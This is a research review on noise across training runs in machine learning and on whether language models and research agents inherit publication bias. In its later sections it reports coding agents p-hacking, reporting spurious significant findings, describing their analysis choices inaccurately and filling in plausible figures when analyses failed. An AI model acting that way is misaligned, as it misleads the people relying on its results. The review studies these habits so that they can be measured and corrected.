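Reinforcement learning is especially noisy because the program's actions determine the data it learns from. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked like those of different algorithms, and a significance test of the difference between the groups gave p = 0.0016.

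A valid test should give such a low p-value in only about one in 600 random splits of identical runs, so the figure is somewhat suspect. The test covered all of training, and successive points on a training curve are not independent. But the warning about small groups of runs was justified, because many papers averaged fewer than five runs or reported only the best few. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) found similar differences between groups of five runs for two algorithms, and noted that several well-known codebases included code to search for the best seed.

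For *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 2,100 times on four tasks. They changed only the data order and the initial weights of the final layer, which held 2,048 of the model's 340 million parameters. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence implies another, the best of 625 runs scored 77.3 percent, while earlier papers had reported about 70 for the same model and setup. On another task, the best run scored 91.4, beating several newer models, including RoBERTa at 90.9.

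Dodge and colleagues also reported that some initial weights were consistently better than others. They chose the best and worst seeds to compare after seeing the scores, which exaggerates the difference. The evidence is still strong on one task (p = 0.000002) but weak on another (p = 0.03).

In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds, for 30 seconds each. Accuracy averaged 90.02 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points, and ranged from 89.01 to 90.83 percent. According to Picard, computer-vision researchers would widely regard the 1.82-point gap between the worst and best seeds as significant.

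The seed is only one source of random variation in results. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied several sources one at a time, with 200 runs for each, on five tasks ranging from classifying images to predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. The choice of examples for the training and test sets caused the most variance. The initial weights usually caused less than half as much, about the same as the data order. The researchers also repeated the whole hyperparameter search 20 times and found that randomness in the search caused about as much variance as the initial weights.

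The size of the test set explains much of the luck in the data. A model with true accuracy p, tested on n independent examples, has a score with standard deviation

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model's true accuracy is 70 percent, its measured accuracy on the 277 examples that Dodge and colleagues used for RTE has a standard deviation of 2.8 points from the sampling of test examples alone. Averaging over many seeds does not remove variation from the data split or the hyperparameter search, so Bouthillier and colleagues recommend varying as many sources of noise as possible at once. They found that individual published improvements on the benchmarks they studied were about as large as the total noise.

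Repeating training runs on large benchmarks takes a lot of compute, and by 2021 researchers in reinforcement learning often ran only a few seeds per task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, 2021) found that intervals and single averages led to substantially different conclusions on a benchmark of Atari games, and argued that researchers should report intervals instead. It also recommended the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. This mean is less sensitive to a few extreme runs, but it can hide a method's occasional complete failures.

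Intervals can also mislead when there are few runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns against concluding from a handful of runs that the variance is low. In one of its examples, showing a difference between two algorithms took as many as 1,000 runs with one type of interval but only 30 with another.

### The best of n runs

Suppose a method's scores are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each score can be written as μ + σZ, where Z is a standard normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The run with the highest Z has the highest score, so

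E[best of n] = μ + σ·c(n)

where c(n) is the expected value of the highest of n standard normal variables. To calculate it, let Φ(z) be the probability that one such variable is below z. All n are below z with probability Φ(z)ⁿ. Differentiating this gives the density of the highest value, and averaging over that density gives

c(n) = ∫ z · n φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

where φ is the normal density, the familiar bell curve. The result is 0.56 for 2 runs, 1.16 for 5, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. Much of the bias therefore comes from the first few runs.

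Suppose two identical methods have scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and researchers run the baseline once but report the best of 20 runs for the "new" method. The expected false gain is 0.5 × 1.87, or about 0.93 points. The new method will come out ahead 20 times out of 21, because the baseline wins only if its single run is the best of all 21. If the researchers rerun both methods with fresh seeds and report every run, the expected gain is zero.

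The table checks the formula by comparing the highest score Picard observed with the one the formula predicts from the mean and standard deviation. The ImageNet runs all started from pretrained networks, which reduces the variation.

| Experiment | Seeds | Mean (%) | Standard deviation | Predicted best (%) | Actual best (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, short training | 10,000 | 90.02 | 0.23 | 90.91 | 90.83 |
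| CIFAR-10, longer training | 500 | 90.70 | 0.20 | 91.31 | 91.41 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 50 | 75.48 | 0.10 | 75.70 | 75.69 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 pretrained without labels | 50 | 75.15 | 0.08 | 75.33 | 75.35 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 50 | 76.83 | 0.11 | 77.08 | 77.09 |

The predictions are within 0.1 points in every row. They would be less accurate for a method that sometimes fails, as BERT did on RTE, because failed runs increase the standard deviation without improving the best run.

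Researchers can introduce this bias without choosing a seed on purpose. Picard points out that each small change to a model also changes the random outcome, so someone who tries 20 useless changes and keeps the best has in effect searched 20 seeds. An agent that repeatedly changes a model and keeps the best-scoring version does the same thing faster. Reviewers may add to the bias by favoring the highest scores among the thousands of papers submitted each year. Picard offered this explanation as plausible and did not measure how many published results the bias affects.

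### How many runs a comparison needs

If researchers run each of two methods N times, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/N). They call a difference significant if it exceeds z₁ times this value, where z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. To detect a true difference Δ with 80 percent probability (the power of the test), they need Δ to exceed that threshold by a further z₂ = 0.84 of the same standard deviations. This gives Δ ≥ (z₁ + z₂)σ√(2/N), and solving for N gives

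N ≥ 2((z₁ + z₂)/Δ)²σ²

For a true difference of one standard deviation, N is 2 × 2.8², or about 16 runs per method. Halving the difference quadruples the required number of runs. In the leaf example, where the standard deviation was 0.4 points, detecting a true lead of 0.1 points would take about 250 runs of each loss.

With five runs of each method, researchers would detect a true difference of one standard deviation only about 35 percent of the time. The observed difference would have to be at least 1.24 standard deviations to count as significant, so every significant result would overstate the true gain by at least 24 percent. This is selection bias again, even though nobody picked a seed.

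The rule treats σ as known. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) applied this kind of power analysis to reinforcement learning, where researchers usually have to estimate σ from a few pilot runs. Such estimates can be very poor. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 points from three runs, with a 95 percent interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

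Running both methods with the same seeds sometimes reduces the number of runs needed. The rule then becomes N ≥ ((z₁ + z₂)/Δ)²V, where V is the variance of the difference between paired scores. If the two scores in a pair are unrelated, V is 2σ² and pairing saves no runs, but V is smaller if a seed tends to raise or lower both scores together.

### Measurements from 2026

Seeds still matter with large pretrained models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek and spent weeks building new training sets to raise its accuracy. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions. One effect, a 6.9-point difference between two types of recipe, held up because they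 had estimated it across 15 separately trained models.

Two of those three runs were almost equal and the third was much worse, so a mean and standard deviation describe them badly. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, found something similar when they trained an agent to operate websites. Five training runs succeeded at clicking a filter for remote jobs 81, 24, 86, 0 and 76 percent of the time. Across three tasks, the seed explained at most 10 percent of the variance, and most of the rest came from the sample of training data and from differences between nominally identical runs. They estimate that, with this much noise, a single-run gain of the size usually published would have the wrong sign about a third of the time. But the amount of noise depends heavily on the task, since teaching the agent to stop when it had finished succeeded 97 percent of the time,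 with a standard deviation of 6 points.

Agents' scores also vary between runs without retraining, as those of the mathematical reasoning models did. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, using two scaffolds (the programs that give a model its tools) and two sampling settings. It ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. Within each combination, the runs' scores had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

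The variation remained even at temperature 0, where the model always chooses the most likely next token. In one example, two attempts at the same problem were identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one began to describe searching for a piece of code, and the other began to describe checking the source. They then used different search commands, and only one solved the problem.

One agent that solved an average of 34.4 percent of the 500 problems had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs. If it had the same chance of solving each problem, the standard deviation would be 2.1 points. The observed figure is lower presumably because the agent solves some problems almost every time and others almost never. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the sample-size rule gives 9 runs per agent to detect a 2-point difference and 36 to detect a 1-point difference. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude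 that many reported gains of 2 or 3 points from single runs could be noise.

How researchers summarize a run also affects how many seeds they need. Reveron-Fonseca compared two small networks, one with memory and one without, on finding a ball in a grid of rooms. About ten paired seeds would be enough to detect a 10-point difference in success rate. A yes-or-no verdict on whether each network had learned the task would take about a hundred, because 76 percent of the variance in that verdict came from chance during evaluation.

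The network with memory outscored the one without by 25 points over 30 seeds, so the gain was not luck. But it was also larger, and it could use its memory to count steps, which helped because each attempt had a time limit. When Reveron-Fonseca made a memory-free network the same size and gave it the time as an input, the gap shrank to 3.3 points. Running more seeds would only have measured the original gap more precisely, without correcting for these other differences.

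### Why researchers rarely repeat large pretraining runs

Sixteen runs per method is practical when a run takes 30 seconds, but pretraining a large language model takes far more compute. Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimizers, so sixteen runs of each would have required 176 pretraining runs at every model size, not counting tuning. Most researchers therefore run each large configuration once and look for ways to estimate the noise with less compute.

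Papers often repeat training only for their smallest model. *ReScraper* (2026), which presents a method for cleaning web text, trained a 400-million-parameter model with five seeds on its own data and five on a rival's. The worst run on its own data scored 0.148 and the best run on the rival's scored 0.145, which is convincing evidence that its data is better at that model size. But noise can change with model size. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), the standard deviation between training seeds on randomly selected text was 0.41 to 0.56 points for models with 1.34 billion parameters and 0.03 to 0.09 for models with 3.33 billion. These figures are rough because each comes from three runs. For one collection of text, drawing different random samples of it at the larger model size gave a standard deviation of 0.45 points, five times that from changing the training seed.

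Other papers repeat one important configuration. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a language model learns better if it first trains briefly on an artificial language. At 3 billion parameters, it compared models with and without this step on three seeds. The step produced large gains on two text-completion tests with every seed, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) instead ran every setup three times and found that the efficiency gain varied unexpectedly widely between identical runs. Despite this variation, most of the artificial languages consistently helped its smallest English models.

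Researchers can also choose a measure that varies less between seeds. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with eight seeds and found that accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly, even with the data in a fixed order. Perplexity was relatively stable, but the paper describes it as an unreliable guide to what a model can do. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* used a smaller check, repeating a few runs with the same seed. The paper acknowledges that this tests whether a result is repeatable, not what would happen with another seed.

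Some groups have released sets of repeated runs. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied a stage of training at which language models do worse than chance on a two-choice test. It checked nine public variants of a 160-million-parameter model, three with different seeds, three with different data orders and three with different initial weights. All nine fell below chance, although the lowest accuracy was 14.7 percent in one run and 30.7 percent in others. With such collections, checking claims about how existing models learn takes little compute, but testing a new training method still requires new runs.

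## Experiments on language models: do they inherit the literature's habits?

Language models learn from a published record in which weak baselines are common and failures are mostly missing. The record is also one-sided in other fields. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, examined about 100,000 political science articles. Among those that used statistics, fewer than 2 percent reported only null results in their abstracts. Economists register many experiments in advance, which makes missing results easier to count. *Research-grade AI*, an article from BITSS, a Berkeley group that promotes open research methods, describes a search for the results of more than 5,000 registered hypotheses. Eight or nine years after registration, only 42 percent had publicly available results.

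A model trained on this literature might learn to overestimate how often new methods succeed, overstate findings when it summarizes them, bend an analysis toward the result someone wants, or choose weak comparisons by default. It could have any of these habits without the others, so each needs its own test. Researchers have tested for the first three, mostly outside machine learning, but not for the choice of weak comparisons.

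### Predicting whether an idea will work

Most studies of prediction ask a model to pick the better of two ideas. This format can measure judgment but not optimism, because the model has to pick one idea from each pair however well it expects both to do. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) instead asked models to predict scores. The researchers started from working solutions to eight past Kaggle competitions, each scoring near the middle of the public leaderboard. Three language models proposed changes to these solutions, wrote the code and trained the modified versions. Five models then read the task, the current code and score, and the proposed change, and predicted the new score. After dropping failed runs and unusable answers, the researchers had 269 ideas to analyze.

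They divided every change by the standard deviation of the actual changes on the same task and counted improvements as positive. For each model, they fitted a line to the predicted changes as a function of the actual ones. R² is the share of the variation in the predicted changes that this line explains.

| Model | R² | Published slope (predicted on actual) | R² divided by slope (actual on predicted) | Right direction (%) |
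|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 82 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 78 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 76 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 69 |

A slope below 1 doesn't establish that a model underestimates how much an idea will change the score. Bansal and colleagues drew that conclusion about all five models because every published slope is below 1. Suppose two independent factors decide how a change turns out, each equally likely to add or remove one point of accuracy, and a forecaster can see only one of them. The best available forecast is +1 or −1, while the actual change is +2, 0 or −2. Whenever the actual change is +2, the forecast is only +1, and a line fitted to the forecasts against the actual changes has a slope of 0.5. But when the forecast is +1, the actual change is equally likely to be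 +2 or 0, which averages +1, so the forecasts are the right size on average.

The same thing happens with any imperfect forecaster whose forecasts are right on average. The actual change A is then the forecast P plus an error unrelated to P, so

slope of P on A = Cov(P, A) / Var(A) = Var(P) / Var(A) = R²

and R² is below 1 unless the forecasts are perfect. With an R² of 0.49, a forecaster could reach a slope of 1 only by making forecasts about twice as large as they should be.

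Fitting the line the other way, with the actual change as a function of the predicted one, shows whether the models' predictions were too large or too small. The slope of that line is Cov(P, A) / Var(P), which equals R² divided by the published slope. The fourth column of the table gives these slopes, which Bansal and colleagues do not report and which are calculated here from the paper's rounded figures. They run from about 0.6 to 0.8, so the actual changes were smaller than the models predicted. For Opus 5.5, each extra unit of predicted improvement came with about 0.8 units of actual improvement. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, and the resulting noise lowers the published slopes but does not bias those in the fourth column.

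Exaggeration differs from optimism because it applies to predicted losses as well as gains. General optimism would show up in the intercept of the published line, which is the average change a model predicts for an idea that made no difference. All five intercepts were close to zero. The models also did not favor their own ideas, rating them only 0.01 standard deviations higher than the other models did (95 percent interval −0.06 to 0.08).

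These results count against a strong general optimism, but the experiment did not test it cleanly. To get outcomes in both directions, Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse. They also reminded the predicting models that changes sometimes hurt or do nothing. Someone who asks an agent whether a promising new loss function will work gives no such warning and doesn't include ideas that are expected to fail. A closer test would use only the ideas meant as improvements and compare their average predicted change with their average actual change. Bansal and colleagues have released the data, so others could run this test.

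When asked for improvements, Fable 5.1 proposed ideas that raised the score 88 percent of the time, GPT-6 Astra 62 percent and Kimi K3 52 percent. These rates would probably be lower for a well-tuned baseline, because the ideas were for mid-table solutions with plenty of room for improvement. Some ideas meant to lower the score also raised it. In a dog-breed recognition competition, for example, GPT-6 Astra proposed making the regularization of an early-stage classifier ten times stronger. Opus 5.5 predicted that this would lower the score by 1.29 standard deviations, but it raised the score by 1.00. An agent that relied on this prediction would have left a simple improvement out of its baseline.

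A model can also predict a score gain accurately without recognizing that the gain is spurious. In one competition, the task was to predict which requests for free pizza on an internet forum succeeded. Fable 5.1 suggested adding a column that recorded whether the giver's username was known. Opus 5.5 predicted that this would improve the score by 2.96 standard deviations, and the actual gain was 2.75. But a giver's username is probably known only when someone has given a pizza, so the column looks like data leakage.

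In biology, language models err in the opposite direction from the literature's bias. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from published experiments. Each question states a hypothesis, for example that a drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells. The model reads the results of related experiments one at a time and gives a probability after each. It never sees the experiment that tested the hypothesis directly. Those direct experiments supported half of the hypotheses. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tended to give the supported hypotheses higher probabilities than the others, but their probabilities were too low on average. Overall, they scored no better than always answering 50 percent.

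A model that had simply absorbed the literature's positive results should have given probabilities that were too high. But most drugs probably don't affect most genes, so a low starting guess may be biologically reasonable and wrong only for this test, which Igoe and colleagues deliberately balanced. Telling the models to start from 50 percent improved calibration only modestly, so the test's balance may not fully explain the miscalibration.

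Igoe and colleagues also checked how far each result should have moved the models. If a result raises a model's confidence in a hypothesis from 50 to 80 percent, it multiplies the odds by 4. The researchers compared these changes with how often the hypotheses turned out to be supported, and summarized the comparison as a slope β on the log odds. A β of 0.5 would mean that the odds should only have doubled, to 67 percent confidence. Every model had a β below 1, and the lowest was 0.13, for an untrained version of the open model Qwen3. Like the reversed slopes for the Kaggle ideas, this analysis runs from the models' beliefs to the outcomes, and it also shows that the models' judgments moved too far. A research agent with this fault would give too much weight to a single lucky run.

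Some evidence of the expected bias comes from the social sciences. Bansal and colleagues cite work by Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) in which language models overestimated the size of experimental effects. The direction of the error therefore seems to depend on the field and the question. Nobody has properly measured it for new machine-learning methods proposed in good faith.

### Summaries that overstate

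A summary overgeneralizes when it drops the limits of an experiment. Suppose the leaf paper reports that its new loss gained 3.1 points on one collection of photographs with one network, and a model's summary says that the loss improves image classification. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) reports that Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) found this kind of overgeneralization in 26 to 73 percent of model-written scientific summaries, and that the models were nearly five times as likely as human summarizers to broaden a claim.

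This is good evidence that models have the habit, but it counts somewhat against the idea that they inherited it, because a model that merely copied people should overgeneralize about as often as people do. The excess may come from later training that rewards short, confident answers. The human summarizers may also have been unusually careful compared with the people who wrote the press releases and news stories in a model's training text.

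Medical research has a closely related problem called spin, in which a paper makes a treatment sound better than the results justify. In one breast cancer trial, the disease took about as long to progress with treatment A as with comparator B (p = 0.43), yet the abstract concluded that A was "at least as effective". A neutral conclusion would be that A was not more effective. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 30 pairs of cancer abstracts, each with a spun and a neutral version, that an earlier team had prepared. None of the trials had a significant result on its main measure. Yun and colleagues asked 22 models to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients.

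Medical experts in the earlier study had rated treatments 0.71 points higher after reading spun abstracts. All 22 models showed a larger difference. They also carried the spin into summaries for lay readers. When three of the models rated the treatments' benefit from these summaries alone, their ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher for summaries of spun abstracts.

Some of the difference in ratings may be due to facts rather than spin, because the neutral abstracts sometimes included results that the spun ones left out. But the experts read the same pairs and changed their ratings much less. The models are also old; the newest dates from about 2024.

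Claude 3.5 Sonnet could distinguish abstracts with spin from neutral ones 97 percent of the time, but even the models that were best at this were swayed by spin more than the experts were. Yun and colleagues found that suitable prompts can reduce the effect. Similarly, a model may be able to explain why a baseline needs tuning and still accept a paper whose baseline wasn't tuned.

Models do much better when they report plain statistics without pressure. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) combined four invented sets of results with four kinds of request and collected 30 reports for each combination. One set contained a real effect. Another contained an apparent effect that was due to the length of the responses being compared. The other two showed no significant effect, one with enough data to be informative and one with too little. The table gives the percentage of reports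 whose main conclusion another language model judged wrong.

| Results | Neutral request | Request for honesty | Request to look for significance | Request for brutal criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0 | 0 | 3 | 97 |
| Effect explained by length | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No effect, enough data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| No effect, too little data | 3 | 13 | 100 | 70 |

With a neutral request, only one of 120 reports was wrong. The request to look for significance did not produce false discoveries either. In most of the reports in the bottom row, the model did not claim an effect but treated the small study as good evidence that there was none. The request for brutal criticism was the most damaging, because it led the model to dismiss a real effect. A harsh reviewing agent used to find illusory gains may therefore reject real ones as well.

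The judge's labels are not fully reliable. Balani and Panda defined a separate label for reports with the right conclusion but a slanted tone, yet the judge gave both labels to nearly every brutal report on the real effect. In any case, a model given a table of finished statistics has little to choose, whereas an agent analyzing raw data can also choose the method.

### Analyses that bend toward a wanted result

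P-hacking means trying several analyses and reporting the one with a significant result. In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, Asher and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents the data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. According to Balani and Panda, the agents kept their estimates stable under ordinary requests and refused direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct. When the researchers presented the same search as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents tried many specifications and inflated the effects, more so when the study's design left more choices open.

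Agents can do the same without a disguised request. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated datasets in which every true effect was zero and asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". A single analysis chosen in advance would give a significant result 5 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54 percent of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88 percent, and the highest rate among the four agents was 98 percent.

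The chance that at least one of k independent tests comes out significant is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. Reporting the best of about 15 tests would give a rate of 54 percent, and reporting the best of about 41 would give 88 percent. The agents' tests were surely not independent, so these numbers only show how strong the selection was. In fairness, someone who asks for a compelling finding seems to want a significant one, and Gunsilius and colleagues, unlike Asher and colleagues, did not ask about a particular effect. But people usually ask a research agent to "find an improvement over this baseline," which is a similar request.

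Gunsilius and colleagues also worked out how to measure the selection. They rerun the agent on many random subsamples of the data and record how often it picks the same analysis again. They then compare the subsamples where that analysis looks at least as favorable as it originally did with all of them:

λ = Pr(agent picks the analysis | its p-value is at most p) / Pr(agent picks the analysis)

By Bayes' rule, if there is no effect, the chance that an analysis the agent picked has a p-value of p or lower is λ × p. If λ is 2, a reported p-value of 0.03 should be corrected to 0.06. In simulations, this correction brought the rate of false findings back to nearly 5 percent.

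On data from a famous study of the minimum wage, λ was almost 2 for GPT-6.1-Sol, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its own search, yet it was 2.42 times as likely to choose an analysis when its result was significant. What agents say about their choice of analysis is therefore poor evidence of how they made it. The agents' own corrections for multiple testing did not solve the problem, because the agents had looked at the data before deciding which tests to correct for.

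An agent's conclusion may be biased even when its estimate is not. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) had Claude Code and Codex repeatedly test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In one condition, the prompt told them to choose, among defensible approaches, the one whose result was closest to the hypothesis. This hardly changed the estimated effects, but Claude Code now mostly concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. Of its 20 plans under this prompt, 12 gave no rule for what would count as support, and at least 10 of those 12 runs concluded that the hypothesis was supported. Under the ordinary prompt, 9 plans had no such rule, and only 2 of those 9 runs reached that conclusion. An auditor who only re-ran the code would find nothing wrong with the estimates.

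Codex changed its rules more often than its verdicts. Five of its 20 plans, up from 1, counted the hypothesis as supported if either of two coefficients was significant. This rule gives a false hypothesis two chances to pass by luck instead of one. The equivalent in a machine-learning paper would be to claim success if the new method wins on either of two datasets.

A target number can also affect the result. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Codex's accuracy rose from 62.1 to 74.1 percent when the prompt asked agents to try alternative approaches and pick the one closest to the original paper's result, perhaps because the task rewards matching the published result. But when an analysis could not be completed, both agents dropped their correct assessment and filled in plausible figures based on numbers in the paper. An agent that re-runs a published baseline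 is in a similar position if it can see the published score.

Newer and more capable models are not necessarily safer. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) gave fourteen models simulated price data from 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged, so the researchers knew the true effect. Some prompts hinted at a preferred outcome without claiming that it was true. The models that were most accurate under neutral prompts often shifted their conclusions most in response to these hints. They suggest that a model that knows more ways to analyze the data also has more ways to reach the preferred answer, and that a capable model may be better at working out which answer is preferred.

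The evidence for this habit is stronger than for the others and comes from several groups and many models. Most of it concerns statistics in the social sciences, and most of the agents were responding to some hint or request. Training on human ratings is known to make models behave in ways that please the person asking, and this tendency could produce all of this behavior even in a model that was never trained on scientific papers.

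### Choosing a weak comparison by default

None of these experiments let a model freely choose its baseline. Bansal and colleagues supplied the starting solution, and the political scientists supplied the data and the hypothesis. Records of full research runs include the comparisons that agents make, but an agent's starting code and its search for a higher score also influence those choices.

A direct test would need few resources. An experimenter could describe a new method and a dataset, allow 100 training runs, and ask a model to plan a comparison. The plan would show which older methods the model includes, how many runs it assigns to tuning each method, and how many seeds it uses. If the model assigns 80 runs to tuning the new method, one to the baseline, and the rest to repeats, it has planned a weak comparison even though it had no code to copy and no score to raise.

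The experimenter should then repeat the question with a request for a fair comparison. If the model plans well only after this reminder, it can follow the right procedure but doesn't do so by default, as with the models that could detect spin. One sentence in the agent's instructions might then fix the problem. A model that plans badly both times would need further training or a fixed protocol.

### Estimates built on assumed values

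Some papers argue that the literature's bias will grow as it passes through research agents, without measuring whether it does. Chauhan defines a "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that hold up. In psychology this is roughly 0.92 − 0.36, or 0.56. Chauhan then multiplies three factors for the stages of an agent's work:

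1.4 (finding papers) × 1.3 (writing) × 1.2 (automated review) ≈ 2.18

Chauhan chose these values after reading studies of publication bias, summaries and language models as judges, but none of the values was measured on a research agent. For example, the factor for finding papers draws on a study of human researchers and journals, in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null ones. The study did not measure what a search tool returns.

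Chauhan acknowledges this and shows that smaller factors still give amplification. But Chauhan's definition requires every factor to be at least 1, so the product can't show that a stage reduces the bias. The underconfident models in the biology test suggest that some stages might. For psychology, the calculation gives 0.56 × 2.18, or 1.22, although a gap between two shares can't exceed 1. Chauhan answers that the result is an index, not a probability, which leaves it unclear what a value of 2.18 would predict. Estimates of the gap exist for drug discovery, psychology and cancer biology, but not for machine learning.

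*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* proposes experiments but does not run them. One would give models the starting details of 200 to 500 finished clinical trials and compare the models' predicted chances of success with the actual outcomes. Another would add records of earlier trials to the prompt: only successes, only failures, both, or both with an explanation of each failure. The paper predicts that showing only successes will make a model's predictions worse than showing no records.

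### An experiment that could identify the cause

Measuring these habits, however accurately, would not show that they come from research papers. Almost all of the experiments tested finished models, which had learned from papers and much other text, and then from human ratings or other rewards. A model that overstates findings might have learned to do so at any of these stages. Comparing models doesn't help much, because most differ in several of these respects at once. Yun and colleagues, for instance, included several specialized biomedical models, which recognized spin about as often as the general open models (63 and 64 percent). One of the biomedical models, BioMistral 7B, is a version of Mistral 7B, a general model in the same comparison, with further training on medical papers. Comparing those two could show only the effect of training on more medical papers, not the effect of training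 on papers with more spin.

To isolate the effect of the papers, an experimenter would have to train copies of the same model on papers that differ only in their comparisons. One could take a few thousand machine-learning papers and rewrite their experiments so that the baseline is either left on its defaults or tuned as carefully as the new method. Papers with tuned baselines would naturally report smaller gains, though, and a model might learn to expect small gains without learning to tune anything. The experimenter should therefore vary the share of failures separately:

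| Training papers | Baseline in the papers | Reported outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| A | defaults | nearly all gains |
| B | defaults | half gains, half failures |
| C | tuned equally | nearly all gains |
| D | tuned equally | half gains, half failures |

Every copy would then do the same tasks: estimate whether new ideas will work, summarize fixed results, analyze data with no real effect, and plan a comparison within 100 runs. If copies trained on C and D give the baseline a larger share of the tuning than those trained on A and B, the models have learned how to divide the tuning from the papers. If copies trained on A and C are more hopeful about new ideas than those trained on B and D, the missing failures are the cause. In both cases the experimenter can count or score the answers without a language model as judge.

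Because results vary with the training seed, each comparison needs about 16 copies on each side to detect a difference of one standard deviation. Both comparisons use all four groups, two on each side, so eight copies per group are enough, for a total of 32. Training that many is practical with LoRA and a small model.

A second version would leave the model unchanged and put a few of the rewritten papers in its prompt, with a no-paper control. This would test whether an agent copies a weak comparison from what it has just read. If the papers have an effect in the prompt but not in training, the problem comes from what the agent reads while working, and better source material would help more than retraining. It would also be useful to give all the trained copies the same later training on human ratings and test them again, since that stage might remove a habit or strengthen it.

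Igoe and colleagues' results suggest that training can change habits of this kind. They trained Qwen3 on biological hypotheses with known outcomes and rewarded accurate probabilities, and its β rose from 0.13 to 0.89, close to the ideal value of 1. When they trained a version on two areas of biology and tested it on the third, it kept much of its calibration but not its ability to tell good hypotheses from bad ones. If machine learning is similar, a model trained on papers with honest comparisons might learn how often new methods fail, but not which old method is the strong baseline in an unfamiliar field.

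A positive result would show that biased papers can cause the habit, but not that they did so in current models, because a few thousand rewritten papers at the end of training may have more influence than the same papers scattered through trillions of words. A negative result would be ambiguous, since a model already trained on most of the real literature might be hard to change. Training a small model from scratch, with and without the faulty papers, would avoid both problems, but a small model may not be able to plan an experiment.

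## Agents observed doing machine-learning research: which comparisons they make and report

Most researchers who study agents in full research runs give the agents a baseline. The agents still decide how much to tune their own method and what to report, and some choose the data and metrics. These runs therefore provide more evidence about how agents treat their own methods in a comparison than about how they would choose a baseline.

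### Two automated scientists and an invented task

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that take a project from an idea to a finished paper. They invented a task that could not have appeared in any language model's training text. Each example is a row of symbols, each with a shape and a color, and its label shows whether the row satisfies a hidden rule, such as having exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The systems had to develop a classifier that learns the rule from labeled rows.

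Because Luo and colleagues made all the data, they could test for four faults separately: choosing easy datasets, peeking at the test data, choosing a flattering measure, and using test scores to decide which experiment to report.

To test how the systems choose data, the researchers made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them random five-letter names and asked each system to pick four. They also listed a previous best score for each dataset, setting it higher for the easier ones. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82.4 percent of the runs where it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 made 47.1 percent of its picks from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it could see the previous scores, and 18.0 percent when it could not. An even spread across the levels would give 20 percent.

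Luo and colleagues concluded that neither system favored datasets on which its own method did well. This is weak evidence that the systems would not do so, because both choose their datasets before running any experiments, when they have no results to go by. It is also unclear whether easy datasets would make a new method look better. Scores on them are high, but if the previous best is 95 percent, a new method can improve on it by at most 5 percentage points.

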